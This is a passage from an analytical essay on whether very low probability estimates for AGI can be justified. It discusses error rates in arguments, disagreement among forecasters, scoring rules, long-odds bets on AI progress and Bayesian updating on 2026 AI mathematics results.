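With a fallback of 20%, staying below 0.1% requires more than 99.5% confidence in the argument. Staying below 1% requires only 95%.

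In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by that year at "significantly less than" 0.1%, with "upwards of 95%" confidence in that figure. If the other 5% is the chance that the argument is wrong, and AGI would have a 2% chance in that case, the possibility of error adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, as much as Bouchard's upper limit. Bouchard later accepted that a single probability should include all of the forecaster's uncertainty.

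The correction applies only once, to the number an argument produces. A forecaster who kept applying it would go from 0.1% to 2.6%, then to 5.0% and 7.2%, and would eventually approach 50% without learning anything new. Someone who says 0.02% may already have allowed for mistakes, but if so, the allowance must have been extremely small.

The correction also applies to people who are almost certain that AGI will arrive, and it lowers their estimates. It hardly changes moderate estimates. With the same 95% trust in the argument and 50% fallback estimate, an estimate of 30% becomes 31%.

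Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning may also be wrong, but this changes little. If there is an even chance that the correction is misguided, the forecaster above should average 0.1% and 2.6%, which still gives about 1.3%.

### How often do careful arguments fail?

Nobody has measured how often arguments about AGI are unsound, so a forecaster has to start from error rates in other fields. Ord and colleagues begin with retractions of published papers. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Most retractions followed honest mistakes, and many flawed papers stay in print, so these figures are probably a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

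Simple slips are common even when the stakes are high. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better and make a mistake in about 1 in 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a study that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits that found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets. The last two figures are weak evidence of how often conclusions are wrong, because a rounding error seldom reverses a conclusion.

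An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. For the whole argument to be sound, all three must be good enough:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculations)

If these are 99%, 97% and 99%, the argument is sound with a probability of about 95%. Each kind of failure has happened in serious work:

- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
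- An American nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.
- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside.

An argument about AGI is more likely to be wrong in its assumptions about how research will go than in its arithmetic, which anyone can check. Bouchard argued that even if someone soon discovered a successor to language models, it would be extremely unlikely to become AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the actual progress of language models would have sounded just as absurd in 2018. In seven years, the approach went from one or two papers to 40,000, attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and led to models that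 could solve olympiad mathematics problems.

Bouchard answered that language models were still not AGI after those seven years. That is a fair reply to the comparison, but Byrnes was mainly arguing for more uncertainty about how quickly a new approach can develop, and an estimate below 0.1% allows for very little uncertainty. *Overconfident Pessimism* makes the same complaint about scientists who say that technology is hard to predict and also that a particular technology must be a long way off, since people who know so little about the future can't rule out an early arrival.

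The retraction rates come from papers about things that had already happened, which other researchers could re-examine. An argument about the next hundred years of research cannot be checked this way, and it relies on concepts, such as generalisation, that researchers define differently. An error rate below 1% for such an argument would be very hard to defend, and even 5% is probably too low.

### What to believe if the argument fails

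A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, pointed out that a flaw in the case for an experiment's safety would mean only that nobody had proved the experiment safe, not that disaster was certain. The formula allows for this, since the fallback estimate can be as low as the evidence warrants. But Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback is usually the hardest number to estimate.

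One of their examples suggests it can be tiny. Before an American particle collider began operating, physicists considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk.

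The safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. But when they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit. Anyone who had used a fallback of 1 in 1,000 would have greatly overestimated the danger.

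AGI is different because researchers are trying to build it, and their systems already do a good deal of the cognitive work that AGI would have to do. Even so, the fallback need not be 50%. Ignorance does not make an event as likely as not, though people often choose 50% when they have no idea. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Reflective Altruism, a blog that criticises arguments of this kind, says that people should support sizeable probabilities for implausible claims with extensive argument rather than just assign them. It objects, for example, to the claim that a 1% chance of something enormous is enough to make it important. The same objection applies to a 50% fallback offered without argument.

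A better fallback is the probability that the evidence supports without the failed argument. Davidson's method, with his central starting estimate, gives AGI a 21% chance by 2126 by any route. If there were a one in three chance that the route was current technology, the fallback would be 7%. Combining this with the original 0.1% and a 5% chance of error gives a total of about 0.45%. A sceptic can therefore allow for a mistaken argument and stay below 1%, but not at 0.1%, because the possibility of error alone contributes 0.35 percentage points.

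The fallback also depends on how the argument fails. If someone finds a small slip in the estimated cost of training, the corrected figure may be nearly the same. If the mistake was to think that neural networks could never learn as efficiently as people, the fallback should be well above 7%, because one of the main obstacles to AGI would not exist. Bouchard's strict definition is a reason for a lower fallback. It requires AGI to match people in reliability, creativity and how little data they need, so a network could fall short of it even if Bouchard were wrong about one of these.

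### Arguments that fail together

A sceptic can reduce the chance of error by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and either one, if sound, would justify a very low estimate. If their errors are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the sceptic's estimate would be 20% without a sound argument, the possibility of error adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall estimate, down from 1 percentage point with a single argument.

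A shared premise removes most of this benefit. Suppose both arguments rely on a claim that has a 3% chance of being false, and each has a separate 2% chance of failing for some other reason. Each still fails about 5% of the time, but both fail together about 3% of the time, twelve times as often as if they were independent.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of using separate arguments. Some people feared that the collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed. They first argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. They then argued that if black holes did not evaporate, they would probably also be unable to lose their electric charge, and we would already know from charged ones made by cosmic rays whether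 they were dangerous. Finally, they calculated that even if this was wrong too, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Even then, some chance of error remains. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. That must be the probability of disaster assuming the physics is right, since nobody can be nearly that sure of the physics. The paper also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain than the risk itself. "Meaningless" is a little too strong, because the calculation does show that a disaster would require a serious mistake in what physicists believe.

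Most of Bouchard's five objections to scaling rely on the same premise, that networks will go on needing far more experience than people do. If researchers found a much more efficient way to train networks, several of these objections would weaken together.

The possibility that another technology will replace deep learning is a more independent reason for a low estimate, because it could hold even if deep learning were capable of AGI. But it still depends partly on the argument about deep learning's limits, because developers have less reason to switch if that argument fails. A sceptic could imitate Giddings and Mangano by supposing that networks do learn to learn efficiently, and then explaining why AGI would probably still come from something else.

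### When a tiny probability is justified

People are often right to give tiny probabilities. Someone who buys one ticket in a lottery with 100 million equally likely tickets should put the chance of winning at one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't get such small probabilities right.

The possibility of error doesn't raise the estimate for a lottery ticket, because the chance of winning is just as low if the draw is rigged. The buyer has no reason to think that anyone has rigged it in favour of this particular ticket. If there is a 1% chance of rigging, and every ticket is equally likely to be favoured, the chance of winning is still one in 100 million.

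Very low estimates for very specific claims are safe for a similar reason. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within a century and every day is equally likely, it has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of arriving on any given day. Even if this calculation contains a mistake, one arbitrary date is unlikely to be much more probable. "AGI from current technology by 2126" is a much broader claim, because it would be true if any laboratory succeeded in any year with any of a vast number of network designs. Researchers do not search at random, so they could find network weights that work even though almost all possible arrangements are useless, just as people write books even though almost all possible arrangements of letters are useless.

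In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky offers a test for claims that lack a lottery's clear structure. Being 99.99% sure of something means claiming that you could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage this with statements like "2 + 2 = 4" but not with ones like "53 is a prime number". You can show that 53 is prime in a few seconds by checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it, but it would be hard to check 10,000 different facts, each by a new method, and make only one mistake.

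To justify an estimate of 0.1% for AGI, someone would have to be able to make 1,000 comparable statements and expect to be wrong about only one. Each statement would be that a technology that thousands of people are working on, and that is still improving, will not achieve its main goal within a century. Anyone who could do this would have an extraordinary understanding of technology. An estimate of 0.02% would require 5,000 such statements.

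The test becomes harder to use as the numbers get smaller. In *When Not to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky says that a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than switching on the Large Hadron Collider. He also says he couldn't make a million statements as well founded as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. The first judgement suggests that he puts the collider's risk below one in a million, and the second suggests that he can't justify an estimate that low. A forecaster can at least imagine a thousand comparable statements, but nobody can survey a million, so a feeling about how many of the million would be wrong is weak evidence.

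An estimate below 1% is not necessarily arrogant. Someone who gave each of 1,000 separate wild inventions a 1% chance, just to be safe, would be predicting that about ten of them would happen, which may be far too many. A low estimate needs a reason that would hold even if the main argument failed, and a higher one needs evidence about the technology.

### Disagreement with informed people

Disagreement is one of the few outward signs that an argument may be flawed. Suppose two people have the same evidence, judge such questions equally well and have heard each other's reasons, yet one gives AGI from current technology a 0.02% chance and the other gives it 20%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to side with either. Advocates of "epistemic modesty" conclude that both people should think like the outsider and move their estimates towards each other, since an opinion is no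 more likely to be right because it is your own. In the strongest version, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any equally well-informed person, and less than a specialist's.

How far the two should move depends on how they combine their estimates. A simple average gives about 10%. Taking the square root of the product of their odds gives about 0.7%, because an extremely low estimate has much more influence under this method. It is not obvious which method to use, but even 0.7% is 35 times the sceptic's original figure.

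Bouchard refuses to raise the estimate. He or she attributes the only impulse to do so to a desire to "herd" towards other people's predictions, which the essay describes as a bad practice. Bouchard distrusts people who are confident that AGI will arrive very soon, because some of them do not know that most experts disagree, but does not want to move the estimate towards those of experts or superforecasters either.

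Bouchard has a point about herding. If each new forecaster copies the average, the group keeps its early mistakes and learns nothing from later forecasters. But forecasters can avoid this by stating two numbers, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also accounts for other people's views. Bouchard's 0.02% could be useful to a group's forecast even if it is a poor basis for a bet.

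Distrust of enthusiasts justifies giving their forecasts less weight, but not ignoring superforecasters or fellow sceptics such as Mathers. In the discussion below the essay, Mathers cited the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 23% for its "rapid" scenario for 2030. Bouchard put the chance at much less than 1 in 10,000, and thought it more likely that John F. Kennedy's assassination was a hoax and that he was still alive. Mathers replied that Kennedy would be 108 and that a crowd had seen him shot.

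Mathers thought that just hearing about the survey should have changed Bouchard's estimate, but Bouchard wanted to read it first. Bouchard's caution was reasonable because the 23% was not strictly a probability that the scenario would happen. Mathers's own estimate is harder to dismiss. He thought AGI was probably about 25 years away and the rapid scenario was very unlikely, but he still gave that scenario about 2% to 3%, at least 200 times Bouchard's upper limit. If Bouchard had given Mathers's view a weight of only 5%, the estimate would have risen from 0.01% to about 0.13%.

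Deferring to other people's opinions also has problems. A forecaster has to decide whose opinions count, and AI researchers, superforecasters and people who build language models disagree with one another. Many of them have also read the same reports, so a hundred similar forecasts may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Hardly anyone has published a probability for AGI from current technology by 2126, so there is no established consensus to adopt.

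Forecasts of AGI by any route can still show how unusual an estimate for current technology is. A discussion of *The Case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Someone who accepted that forecast but gave AGI from current technology a 0.02% chance by the same date would have to think that, if AGI arrived by then, there was only a 1 in 2,500 chance that it came from current technology.

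Suppose a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI within the century at 0.02% learns that equally well-informed people put it at 20% on average. Under the strongest form of modesty, the forecaster should move close to 20%. Giving the other people's view a weight of only 10% raises the estimate to about 2%. The estimate will more than double unless that weight is about 0.1% or less, which would require near certainty that the others' view is uninformative. A forecaster who moves to 2% because of the disagreement should not then add the full correction for a mistaken argument, because that disagreement is a large part of the evidence that the argument may be mistaken.

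## How can a very low estimate be tested before the century is over?

It helps to know where an estimate such as 0.02% came from before testing it. Bouchard chose it by comparing AGI with an American election. The earlier limit of 0.1% was the chance that a third-party candidate such as Jill Stein would become president, which Bouchard thought was clearly higher than the chance of AGI by 2032. Bouchard wanted something better than a round number, and lowered the limit to 0.02% because the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given Evan McMullin, an independent candidate, a 1 in 5,000 chance in 2016.

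McMullin's chance was partly a guess too. He won only in simulations where neither main candidate had a majority in the Electoral College, and Nate Silver, who ran the site, assumed that the House of Representatives would then choose McMullin 10% of the time. If Silver had assumed 50%, McMullin's chance would have been 0.1%, the same as Bouchard's starting estimate.

Bouchard also compared AGI by the end of 2034 with being struck by lightning, which has about a 1 in 135,000 chance of happening to a given person over nine years. AGI again seemed less likely, which would put its probability below 0.0007%. This and the earlier figure are both upper limits, so they are consistent, but one is 27 times the other.

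A commenter objected that elections and AGI are unrelated, and asked whether AGI had become five times less likely because of better odds for one candidate ten years ago. Bouchard replied that the feeling about AGI had stayed the same and only its translation into a number had changed. That is a fair answer, but it means the number is only as reliable as the translation. Bouchard admits that two people with very similar feelings about Stein's chances might give figures that differ by a factor of 100. If the same is true of AGI, two people with very similar feelings about it could give estimates of 0.02% and 2%.

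Bouchard first attached 95% confidence to the estimate, which puzzled commenters because a probability already includes the forecaster's uncertainty. One of them suggested that the 95% would make sense as confidence that ten times as much study would still lead to an estimate below 0.02%, but Bouchard dropped it instead.

Another commenter thought numbers obscure more than they reveal on a subject this speculative. Bouchard agreed that any precision is an illusion, but defended numbers as clearer than phrases like "extremely unlikely", which guides have to define with numbers anyway. This is a good reason to give a number, but it does little to justify 0.02% over 1%. Bouchard told Mathers that "less than 1%" would be enough to start the discussion, and that the exact figure below that made little difference to it.

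### Scoring a forecast near zero

Scoring rules turn a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under both rules, forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they state the probability they believe.

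| Forecast of AGI | Brier, no AGI | Brier, AGI | Logarithmic, no AGI | Logarithmic, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.02% | 0.00000004 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 | 8.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.02%, whatever happens. The logarithmic score distinguishes them clearly if AGI arrives, in which case it also gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty. Under the logarithmic score, someone who said 0.02% does better than someone who said 1% by only about 0.01 if AGI doesn't arrive, but worse by 3.9, about 400 times as much, if it does. A forecaster should therefore choose 0.02% over 1% only if the real chance is below about 0.25%.

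One outcome can't settle much between two low estimates, so a test needs many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster makes n comparable, independent forecasts and none of the events happens. This result favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of

(0.999/0.99)^n

Each event that fails to happen increases the factor favouring 0.1% over 1% by less than a hundredth, so it takes about 330 non-events to reach 20 to 1. Telling 0.02% from 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,700. If one of the events does happen, it favours 1% over 0.1% by a factor of ten, and the forecaster needs about 250 more non-events to offset it.

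A sceptic could test their judgement on one-year forecasts, since nobody has 330 century-long forecasts to check. They could publish a list of a few hundred things they think AI won't do within a year, and give each a probability of 1% or less. The results would show whether the sceptic's low probabilities are reliable, as long as the items didn't all depend on the same advance in AI, but would be much weaker evidence about 2126.

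Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one person gives AGI from current technology a 1% chance by 2126 and another gives it 20%, each with a constant yearly chance. Ten years without AGI would favour the first estimate by a factor of only about 1.02. Bouchard similarly says the argument with Mathers cannot be "practically falsified or settled". If the "rapid" scenario hasn't happened by 2031, both Mathers's 2% to 3% and Bouchard's 0.01% will still look reasonable.

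### Bets at long odds

A century-long bet is a poor way to test whether people really believe a very low estimate, partly because the bettors would be dead before it was settled. The stakes would also be too lopsided. Someone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance should be willing to risk almost $999 to win $1, or almost $5,000 if they give it 0.02%. But $1,000 invested at 1% a year earns about $1,700 over a century, so it makes no sense to tie it up that long to win a dollar.

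People who bet on AGI have a different problem, because their winnings will be worth very little to them if AGI makes everyone rich or destroys the economy in which money is useful. One solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start and the other person to repay with interest if AGI has not arrived by an agreed date. This can work over ten years, but over a hundred, the other person's descendants would have to repay the loan. If there is even a 2% chance that they won't, the terms of the loan can't show whether the sceptic puts the probability of AGI at 1% or 0.1%.

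In *Invitation for bets*, Bouchard calls it pointless to bet on AGI within five to ten years but agrees to anyway, for small sums that go to the winner's choice of charity. A sceptic can't express a very low estimate with small sums, though, because at 5,000 to 1 they would risk $100 to win two cents.

Bouchard also offers to bet that the AI industry is in a bubble, and that North America will not have 100,000 fully self-driving vehicles within three years. These bets are easier to settle but provide less evidence about AGI. Bouchard once asked the effective altruism forum whether a crash would change anyone's mind about AGI coming soon, and the only person who answered said it wouldn't. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor gave a crash about a 25% chance and the other gave it 4%, but both expected AI to develop more gradually than the best-known fast forecast, so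 they won't learn much about AGI whoever wins.

### What sceptics have actually bet on

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that AI would pass no more than one of several milestones by the start of 2026. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the terms, which included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU. Barnett conceded the next year. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found the problems easier than expected when he looked at them himself. He lost mostly because he had misjudged the test, so the loss taught him little about AGI, and his median date for it moved by only a few years.

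Besiroglu later took the other side, betting the mathematician Daniel Litt $250 against $750 in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would, without human help, write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt in February 2026 as expecting to lose. Litt conceded in August, after OpenAI announced that Astra had produced ten significant results, although no AI had yet written a paper of the required kind.

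Litt's reasons are more useful to a forecaster than the result, because they show how an accurate list of missing human abilities can still lead to a bad forecast. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he says he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In fact, the models do only a small part of what mathematicians do, and they still lack many human skills. But they know so much that they can often manage without those skills, and the skills they did need were easier to acquire than he had expected.

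Marcus has offered the most bets. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet on whether AI could do three of five tasks. Musk has not responded to two later offers of a million dollars. In a related Metaculus forecast, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, users gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.

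Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide.

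Three of the tasks are to write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay and make a Nobel-quality discovery, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of these, even if it does everything else on the list. Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The bet is still open. The day before OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks solved was "approximately zero". Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the video game task may be within reach. Another task is to convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check, with success on 20 papers out of 20. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI supplied proofs in this form with about 45% of the mathematics papers it released in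 October, which is progress but well short of 20 out of 20.

If these sceptics cared only about the money, accepting each bet implies an upper limit on the chance they gave AI of succeeding:

| Sceptic | Sceptic's stake | Opponent's stake | Implied limit on AI's chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | equal | equal | 50% | conceded |
| Litt | $750 | $250 | 25% | conceded |
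| Marcus | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% | open until the end of 2027 |

None of these limits is close to 1%. Marcus would have profited on average even if he had thought AI 90% likely to succeed, and the terms of the bet include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Litt's loss isn't very surprising, since an event with a 25% chance happens quite often. These bets test whether sceptics can predict the next few years of AI, but they don't test a very low estimate for AGI.

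### Updating on evidence

Evidence short of AGI itself can still change the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if current technology leads to AGI) / (probability of the evidence if it doesn't)

An estimate of 0.02% is odds of 1 to 4,999. If the evidence is 20 times as likely in futures where current technology leads to AGI as in futures where it doesn't, the odds become 20 to 4,999, which is a probability of about 0.4%. The table shows the new estimate for two strengths of evidence.

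| Estimate before | Evidence 3 times as likely | Evidence 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% |

No evidence can raise an estimate that starts at 0%, which is a better reason to avoid that number than the unlimited penalty. An estimate that starts at 0.02% can stay below 1% after one strong surprise but not after several. For example, three independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times as likely if current technology leads to AGI as if it doesn't, would raise it to about 62%.

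Bouchard argued that language models should not have led anyone to raise the probability of AGI they held in 2018. By Bayes' rule, this means that everything language models did from 2018 to 2025 was at least as likely if they were a dead end as if they were not. That might be true of any one ability, but it is an extreme claim about all of them together.

### New ideas and the Riemann hypothesis

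Bouchard said that important evidence for AGI arriving soon would include language models coming up with correct new ideas in science, philosophy or another field. The models would have to do the creative work themselves, not just help people search the literature. In November 2025, Bouchard believed that no language model had yet had such an idea, and doubted that one would even with a million times more data and computing power.

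This was already debatable, because Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found new solutions to mathematical problems earlier in 2025 by having language models propose programs and a computer score them. A sceptic could credit the people who set up the search, but that became harder to argue in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede list some of that year's results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though people argued over how much credit human mathematicians deserved.

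In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Bouchard had asked for only one example, which does not require progress on the other 91%.

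On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs.

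Hardly anyone expected an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that someone at a dinner the night before asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had still put the date at 2035.

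Of these results, the October manuscripts better match Bouchard's condition, because the model mostly worked from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. The condition was about AGI arriving soon, but the results are also relevant to the estimate for the century, since they contradict one of Bouchard's main reasons for thinking that scaling could not work. Bouchard's other reasons, such as slow learning, don't depend on that one.

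How far surprising results should move the estimate depends on why the sceptic expected AI to fail. Results that were just as surprising to people who thought current technology could lead to AGI would be no evidence either way.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that, if current technology never leads to AGI, the reason is that language models can't produce new ideas. The other 10% is for a different reason, that they succeed only where a computer can check the answer. Suppose results like those of 2026 had a 0.1% chance under the first reason, a 2% chance under the second, and a 6% chance if current technology leads to AGI. The sceptic's average is then

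0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The results are about 20 times as likely if current technology leads to AGI as if it doesn't, so an estimate of 0.02% rises to about 0.4%. The reasons for doubt change even more, with the explanation based on checking rising from 10% of the sceptic's doubt to about 69%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a sceptic can accept that a main argument has failed and still reasonably stay below 1%. Another hundred theorems would matter less because they are likely under both remaining possibilities, so the results of 2026 shouldn't count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence.

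### Is mathematics a special case?

Sceptics who already favoured the explanation based on checking have less to revise. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that it brings AGI much closer. He argues that Claude needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Claude also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing in Lean. Medicine and business have no comparable resources. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

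Marcus's point about guidance is right for the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. It is much weaker for the October manuscripts. Marcus also compares the proof to the 1997 victory of the chess computer Deep Blue, which led to little outside chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and legal documents.

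The argument about checking is the strongest of these. A proof checker can grade a model's attempts during training and reject wrong answers afterwards, and nothing comparable exists for a business strategy or a novel. Software vulnerabilities fit the same pattern, since a program can often test whether a flaw is real. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. For two widely used projects, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra reports were marked as AI-assisted. But the number of flaws known to have been exploited grew much more slowly, so the rise in discoveries may overstate the practical effect.

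Yudkowsky accepts nearly the same account of what happened but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and he thinks that includes improving AI itself. If he is right, success in checkable work could lead to systems better at everything else. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how much checkable work can achieve. AI research does produce measurable results, such as lower pretraining loss. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better judgement about things nobody can measure, so neither has proved his case.

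De Toffoli and Duede object for a different reason. They think a proof should give people insight they can share, and that a proof nobody understands doesn't. Many mathematicians would agree, and Marcus complains that no new techniques have come out of the 17 million lines so far. The objection matters if AGI has to do all of a mathematician's job, which includes explaining proofs and choosing good questions. But it doesn't support the premise that language models can't find new, correct results, because a computer has checked that the result is correct.

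### Predictions stated in advance

A sceptic can explain almost any AI success by saying afterwards that the task turned out to be narrow. The explanation is more convincing if the sceptic said beforehand which tasks AI would manage. By his own account, Marcus did this for mathematics in 2024, and his list with Brundage covers books, films and law, where results are hard to check. *2025 in AI predictions* also records his forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He seems to have been right, though many people who expect AGI would have agreed with him.

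The evidence so far is less favourable to Bouchard, who said that new ideas would be a sign of progress towards AGI and that the ARC-AGI tests were perhaps the only benchmarks that could show any. A year later, the best models scored close to 100% on the newest of these tests. Bouchard also expected the valuations of AI companies to crash and wanted people to treat this as evidence. A crash would be weaker evidence than Bouchard suggests, because a company can lose money on a very capable model. Mathers pointed out that AI could also earn vast revenues without being AGI.

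Useful predictions need a deadline, a probability and a task that someone else can judge. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five subjects, including logistics, video and mathematics, and in each it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. One task was to play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, but it took about 112,000 steps, which shows why a prediction should also specify how well the AI has to do the task.

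Tasks where feedback is slow or depends on human judgement would be good tests for a sceptic who relies on the argument about checking. Examples include running a small business for two years, or learning a hospital job from a few weeks of supervision, as a new employee would. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of doing such a task by 2030 if current technology will lead to AGI this century, and a 5% chance if it won't. Success would multiply the odds of AGI by ten, and failure would divide them by 1.9. Five such failures, if independent, would lower an estimate of 20% to about 1%, so a sceptic could justify 1% from evidence within a few years.

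But 50% is probably too high, because a technology that reaches AGI only in 2080 may well fail all five tasks in 2030. Suppose the chance of success on each task by then is only 15% in futures where current technology leads to AGI, and still 5% in the others. One success would then triple the odds, but five failures would lower an estimate of 20% only to about 12.5%. Early successes can therefore undermine a very low estimate for the century much faster than early failures can support it. To get stronger support from failures, the sceptic has to repeat such tests for decades, or find a task that any technology on its way to AGI would almost certainly manage by 2030.
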